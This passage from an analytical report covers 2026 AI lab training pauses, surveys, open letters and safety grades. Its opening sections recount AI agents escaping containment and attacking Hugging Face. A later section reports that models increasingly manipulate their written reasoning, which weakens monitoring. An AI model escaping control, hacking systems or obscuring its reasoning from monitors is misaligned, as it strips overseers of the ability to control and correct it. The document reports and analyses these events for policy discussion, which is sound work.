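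| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most advanced models | Escape of 20 September | At most 11 days, until 1 October | Gap closed and further tests passed |

The labs stopped training mostly because of accidents. OpenAI began its two-week pause in late July, before it had concluded that Astra might be critical. Anthropic had known for months how capable Mythos was, but it suspended its riskier training only after the incidents. In response to what they learned about their models' capabilities, both labs mainly restricted access and improved security. The main exception is the partial hold on Astra, which came less than three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have made OpenAI apply its threshold more strictly.

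OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But it also wrote that the incident and the evidence about Astra had together made the work more urgent. The order of events suggests that Astra alone would not have led to the July pause, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done about Astra without the attack.

The companies seem to have learned something from the accidents. In May OpenAI let an evaluation continue after signs of an escape, but in September it stopped its most capable models over a much smaller escape. Anthropic found several old incidents because a rival had admitted to one. This is closer to Shah's hope that developers would learn from survivable failures than to Yudkowsky's law of continued failure. But Shah expected researchers to correct the underlying cause, and the September escape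 showed that OpenAI had not yet closed every way out.

A short pause can be careful if the fault takes only a few weeks to repair, but both companies resumed work before solving the underlying problem. OpenAI still regarded keeping models aligned as a challenge for the whole field, and Anthropic had not finished analyzing its incidents when it resumed most of its training. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research was longer and much broader.

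Competition partly explains why the labs stopped so little of their work. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Each wanted to look safe without losing customers to a more capable rival. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to talk less about disaster.

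The companies also had commercial reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The pauses may therefore have harmed the companies less than the lost training time suggests.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the August pause was a good sign. She argued that labs should slow down for as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, not for a fixed period. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step, but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Another commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time the labs should act before they lost control of anything.

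### Keeping the cryptography findings secret

Both Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they discovered, independently of each other, that some of the cryptographic methods used to keep the internet secure have weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their announcements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

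The companies had already told the US government about the weaknesses. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They also began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both planned to move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

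They did not announce a pause in the research. According to a New York Times report summarised by Digg, the National Security Agency had asked them to pause and wanted a small team to coordinate any further work with it. The statement does not mention this request. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

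That argument is stronger for cryptography than for training more powerful AI. The weaknesses already exist, so finding them early gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, whereas a more powerful model can't do harm until someone trains it. But the labs found the weaknesses with unreleased models, so few others may be able to find them yet. A short pause in the search might therefore have helped adversaries very little.

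The labs' choice resembles Szilard's wartime secrecy, which also hid results without slowing the research. The researchers lose public credit, and the secrecy may be imperfect, since anyone who read the joint statement learned there were weaknesses to find. Without an announcement, though, other organisations would have had less reason to hurry.

Unlike the summer's training pauses, these precautions followed a discovery about what the models could do, and no accident is known to have prompted them. They also let the research continue.

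## Do surveys, open letters and outside ratings show the AI field growing more cautious?

The training pauses of 2026 involved two companies. Surveys and open letters cover many more people over a longer period, but they show only stated caution. Outside groups have also graded AI companies since 2023. These grades come closer to measuring what companies do, although graders can see only what the companies publish or what journalists uncover.

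### What researchers say in surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers who have published at major conferences. It has asked them whether society should give AI safety research more priority and how likely advanced AI is to lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Wanted more priority for safety research | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
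|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 49% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% | 5% |

Support for safety research rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It hardly moved in 2023, although by then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made AI's progress obvious to almost everyone. These figures may understate the change, because researchers were saying whether they wanted more safety work than was being done at the time. If the amount of safety work had grown between surveys, those who still wanted more were asking for a higher level than before.

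The estimates of danger are rough. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that the typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was about people losing control of AI, though this narrower disaster can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it. Most of the people contacted never replied, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did.

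Wanting more safety research is different from wanting to slow down. In 2023, about 35% of respondents wanted AI progress over the next five years to be slower than it was then, and about 38% wanted it to be faster. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report. About 70% disagreed that research towards AGI should halt until someone finds a way to control it fully.

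### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, the same month he set up his own AI company, xAI. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading lab announced a pause.

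Two months later those three chief executives did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war, but contained no specific request.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the means to slow automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and by September more than 1,300 people had signed.

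The signers wanted the option to slow down later and did not ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause." Their request was much smaller than the one in the 2023 pause letter but more practical than the extinction statement, and it came from people whose own work a slowdown would restrain.

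About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter by the evening of publication, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz quotes these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, from a count that used LinkedIn to estimate each company's size. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff, so they may never have contacted many of the people who did not sign.

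Mowshowitz thought the careful wording was worth it because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring.

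The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which Altman said he had felt "viscerally". But the attack can't explain all of the change in what companies were saying, because some of it came earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, when it said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Within days, OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, though neither company offered to go first.

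### Calling for a slowdown while automating research

In September, Pachocki (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped and expected that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments or independent auditors to enforce such standards, so that the companies' own frameworks would become requirements for everyone.

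His worry had a technical basis. OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, and this monitoring had become less useful with Astra. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which the company has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down.

In the same essay, Pachocki said OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He saw this as the only way to stay at the frontier, but he did not think greatly speeding up such research was right for the field as a whole. He also thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other dangerous AI.

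According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported on the same day that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. Fortune (2026) adds that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run was on hold then. The pause may have freed computers for smaller experiments, but it evidently did not slow all of the company's research.

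Pachocki's position is consistent, since someone can want every lab to slow down and still think his own should keep up if the others don't. A lab leader's alarm is therefore a poor guide to how fast his lab will go. OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models two weeks after the essay because an agent had escaped, not because it had adopted a slower pace.

### Objections to slowing down

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." The signers replied that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone. That doesn't explain why the companies need to wait for Washington before making an agreement among themselves. In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the companies to negotiate one immediately and let independent parties verify it, according to *Lawmakers Behind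 State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Competition law may be an obstacle. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, mentioned antitrust problems.

Other critics think that American restraint would only help China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." A column in Huxiu, *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* ("We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes frighten us", 2026), argued from the Chinese side that a country that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down, and that China should keep its own pace. Pachocki had proposed both staying at the front and slowing everyone down, and the columnist pointed out that OpenAI could do only the first by itself.

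On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Other critics suspected the leading labs of wanting rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, but nobody has shown that this was the signers' motive.

The companies' actions when governments propose rules are a better test of their sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the state's AI safety law, accused them of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting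 serious incidents. A company could reasonably oppose a badly written audit law, but a verified slowdown would need outside audits, among other tools.

### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years working on how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first".

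He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), though he still owned shares in OpenAI. So he gave up more than most people who have resigned from AI companies over safety. But he also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he was afraid of what competitive pressure would lead to.

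Anthropic does not appear to have replied officially. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, publicly agreed with part of what Coxon had said and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. He thought companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

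Coxon also said that many executives soften their language in public and express more fear privately, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). If he is right, critics are wrong to dismiss the warnings as marketing, because these executives understate their fear in public.

These statements are some evidence against Shah's 2020 prediction that developers would hold off building AGI if they all knew of the danger. Hubinger and Marks say the risk is substantial, and both still work at a company that is building more capable models. Shah could answer that his condition has not been met, since leaders such as Zuckerberg plainly disagree about the danger. But the staff of a single company seem able to share this belief and still continue building.

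The Associated Press reported that in October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside group reviewing its monitoring, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages to staff about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

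Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what information the researchers shared. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from people with good intentions. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could make other employees more hesitant to talk to outside reviewers.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has published four editions of its *AI Safety Index*. For the 2024 edition, seven experts graded six companies on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. The table converts the overall grades to numbers, where 4 is an A, 2 is a C and 0 is an F. The 2024 scores come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

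| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
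| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Average of the six companies in every edition | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The average score for the six original companies rose during 2025 and then fell slightly. The institute changed its indicators for each edition and replaced some of the graders, so small changes in the scores mean little. The three leading companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions.

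Companies can also raise their grades by disclosing more. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta's score rose after it answered the institute's questionnaire, which it had ignored for the previous edition, and xAI's score fell after it stopped answering. The graders also credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so the changes were not due to disclosure alone.

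The experts gave their lowest grades for "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The best grade in this category was D+ in 2024, D in both 2025 editions and D+ again in 2026, while the companies' models improved greatly.

Human trials of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology seem to have declined. In the July 2025 edition, the institute praised Anthropic for running the only such trials. A year later, the graders found that no company had run human trials on the flagship model they were assessing, perhaps because such trials are slow.

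The graders also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in the December 2025 edition to B- in the next edition. The grade covers how thoroughly a company identifies risks and assigns responsibility for them, so a more detailed framework can score better even after the company removes its most demanding promise.

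Several of the graders are well known for their concern about advanced AI, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. This could make the grades too harsh, but it is less likely to explain a change between editions. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

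The low scores of Chinese companies are harder to interpret. The institute warned in July 2025 that publishing safety policies is less customary in China, where companies already face regulation of advanced AI. Still, Z.ai promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so by June 2026. DeepSeek had not published one by then either, although its employees became more outspoken about the risks of advanced AI in 2025.

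### Transparency and broken promises

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on transparency out of 100. In the first year, ten companies scored between 12 and 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average was 37 that year and 58 in 2024, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 41 for 2025.

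Changes to the index caused part of the fall. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and graded four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26) and xAI (14). Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 50. Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, even though its safety grade rose slightly that year. OpenAI lost 14 points. Among the six companies graded in all three years, Anthropic moved from fifth place to second. But this index covers more than safety, including matters such as training data and copyright, so a company could lose many points without becoming less careful.

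A more direct test is whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score companies on eight commitments made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average for 16 companies was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security that they kept private because the details could help thieves.

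### Whether words and practice moved together

The companies whose staff sounded more worried in 2026 also tended to get better safety grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank in the same order on the share of employees who signed the July letter and on the institute's index, and xAI ranks low on both. The link exists partly because the institute's grades give companies credit when their leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks.

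Between December 2025 and July 2026, lab leaders began calling for ways to slow the whole field down, but the three leading companies' safety grades barely changed. All three had also weakened their promises to pause.

The institute collected its evidence before 3 June, however, so the latest grades do not reflect that summer's training pauses or OpenAI's new monitoring.
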